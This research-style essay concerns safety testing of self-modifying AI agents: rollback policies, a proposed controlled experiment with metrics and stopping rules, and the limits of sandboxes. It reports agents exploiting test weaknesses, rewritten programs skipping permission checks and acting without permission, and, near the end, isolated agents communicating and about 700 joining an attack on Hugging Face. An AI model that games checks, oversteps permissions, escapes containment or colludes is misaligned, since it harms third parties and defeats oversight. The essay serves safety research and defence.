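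An agent might also learn to exploit weaknesses in the test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive edit a smaller share of a total error budget and lets researchers check results as they arrive. It combines published statistical methods but does not prove that the combination is safe when the agent under test also proposes the edits.

### What should run when a change fails?

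Even a good test helps only if its result determines which version runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied small programs that had to check permissions before acting. A language model repeatedly rewrote the programs, in many runs to make them cheaper to operate. One such change stored the result of a permission check and reused it until a local access token changed.

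Skipping some permission checks was safe under the original rules. The researchers then added a rule that allowed permission to be withdrawn at a higher level without changing the token. The original programs still worked because they checked every request, but some of the programs that skipped checks kept acting without permission.

In 48 runs using search code from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and a similar system, 22 kept selecting an unsafe program because they relied on its score from before the scoring rule changed, even though each had a correct program in its archive. Rescoring the programs under the new rule eliminated every unsafe selection that the original tests could detect, but independent tests still found that three of the 48 selected programs were unsafe.

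Rejecting bad edits can also leave a fault in place. If the current version and all its proposed replacements fail, a system that keeps the current version continues to run code already found to be unsafe. In the 14 matched cases where this happened, returning to the original program always restored safety, while keeping the current version never did.

Results also depended on which version of the code was repaired. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were unsafe after six generations of repeated edits to the current code, compared with one when the edits were made to the original. The difference varied between models, and stronger models were better at repairing the failed code.

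An old version may be unsafe under new rules, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues test the fallback under current conditions and pause the agent if no version passes. MOSS would need a similar test before restoring an old version, since a record that it once worked doesn't show that it is still safe. These controls need not prevent useful changes. In the main experiment, runs with full testing or a tested rollback ended with correct programs and cut operating costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of the tests. However, the tasks were small, and the researchers could specify exactly which actions were allowed.

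### An informative experiment

Existing studies rarely separate the effects of editing code from the effects of adapting in any form. A useful experiment would compare three groups of agents with the same seed, model, practice tasks and token budget. The first group would never change. The second could change only its prompts, skill files and memory, and the third could also edit its harness code, except for the evaluator and the other protected parts.

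The text-only group matters because saved text can also make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded more often soon after they began to reuse saved experience. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) also reports declines in safety after changes to models, memory, tools and workflows. Without a text-only group, researchers could blame code edits for a decline that saved notes would have caused anyway.

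In the proposed experiment, researchers would freeze a copy of each agent every ten rounds and test it on held-out tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that trade in simulated markets and learn through memories, skills and workflow rules. It also repeats tests with the saved material switched off, to check whether that material caused the change in performance. Researchers could run the same check in the proposed experiment by temporarily restoring the seed's code.

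The tests should cover both safety and code quality:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Response to harmful requests | Share refused, with harmless requests mixed in |
| Respect for permissions | Forbidden actions in the outside log, and permitted jobs completed |
| Honest reporting | Tests the agent says it ran, compared with the outside log |
| Preservation of old features | Share of tests from earlier rounds that still pass |
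| Ease of maintenance | Time an independent programmer needs to make a specified change |
| Recovery from a fault | Rounds the agent needs to repair a bug that researchers plant |

Counting completed jobs prevents an agent that refuses everything from looking safe. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting point for measuring recovery. Agents that shared experience needed an average of 1.4 rounds to fix bugs in their harness, compared with 5 for agents that evolved separately. The text-only agents in the proposed experiment could not repair such a bug, so researchers would record whether the agents worked around it.

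Each checkpoint should use new held-out tasks. At round 40, the researchers could change a permission rule to see whether earlier shortcuts become unsafe and how long they stay in use.

The experiment would need more than a few runs per group. If serious trouble develops in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs, and a 12% chance that it won't appear in any of 20. Averages can hide such cases, so the researchers should report every run. With one of the methods that Lin and colleagues tested, agents forgot earlier skills slightly more on average than unchanged agents did, but the gap in the worst tenth of cases was about ten times as large.

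Cost would be an obstacle, since twenty runs for each of the two changing groups would total about $880,000 at the price of DGM's original SWE-bench run. Starting with shorter coding tasks, like Polyglot's, would be more affordable.

The researchers should publish a stopping rule before the first run. For example, a run could end immediately if an agent gained access to its evaluator, the outside logs or another computer. A group could pause if its average refusal rate were at least 10 points below the seed's at two checkpoints in a row. All other runs would last 80 rounds.

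Fixing the stopping rule in advance protects the results as well as the computers, because it prevents researchers from ending the experiment when the numbers happen to favor their view. Eight independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeated checks on the same agents are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the rule should still account for the repetition.

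If the text-only and code-editing agents became less safe by the same amount, forbidding code edits would not prevent much of the problem. If safety fell clearly more among the code-editing agents, that would support tighter limits on code changes. Even if none of the 20 code-editing runs had a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The result would also apply only to the models and tasks in the experiment.

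### Stronger models and the limits of isolation

All these plans depend on the sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the agents' test environment as a sandbox separate from the company's internal systems and the public internet.

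The agents were taking a security test, but experiments on self-modification rely on the same kind of isolation. The fact that a sandbox held a weaker model is poor evidence that it will hold a stronger one, so researchers should test it again with each new model before letting that model edit any code. They should also examine every service the agents can reach, because even a service with a harmless purpose is part of the sandbox's boundary. The command tool in *Hyperagents*, for example, had no internet access but could install common software from a package mirror.

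Running agents on separate computers, with no passwords or data that matter elsewhere, would limit the damage if an agent escaped. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *Hyperagents* warns that its safeguards may become strained or infeasible for more capable systems.

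Before using a stronger model, researchers need evidence about what it tries to do when a task is impossible or a forbidden shortcut is available. They could begin with a few agents, short runs, and a monitor outside the sandbox that can stop a run. If an agent tries to escape the sandbox and fails, the run should still end, because a more capable model might succeed with the same approach.
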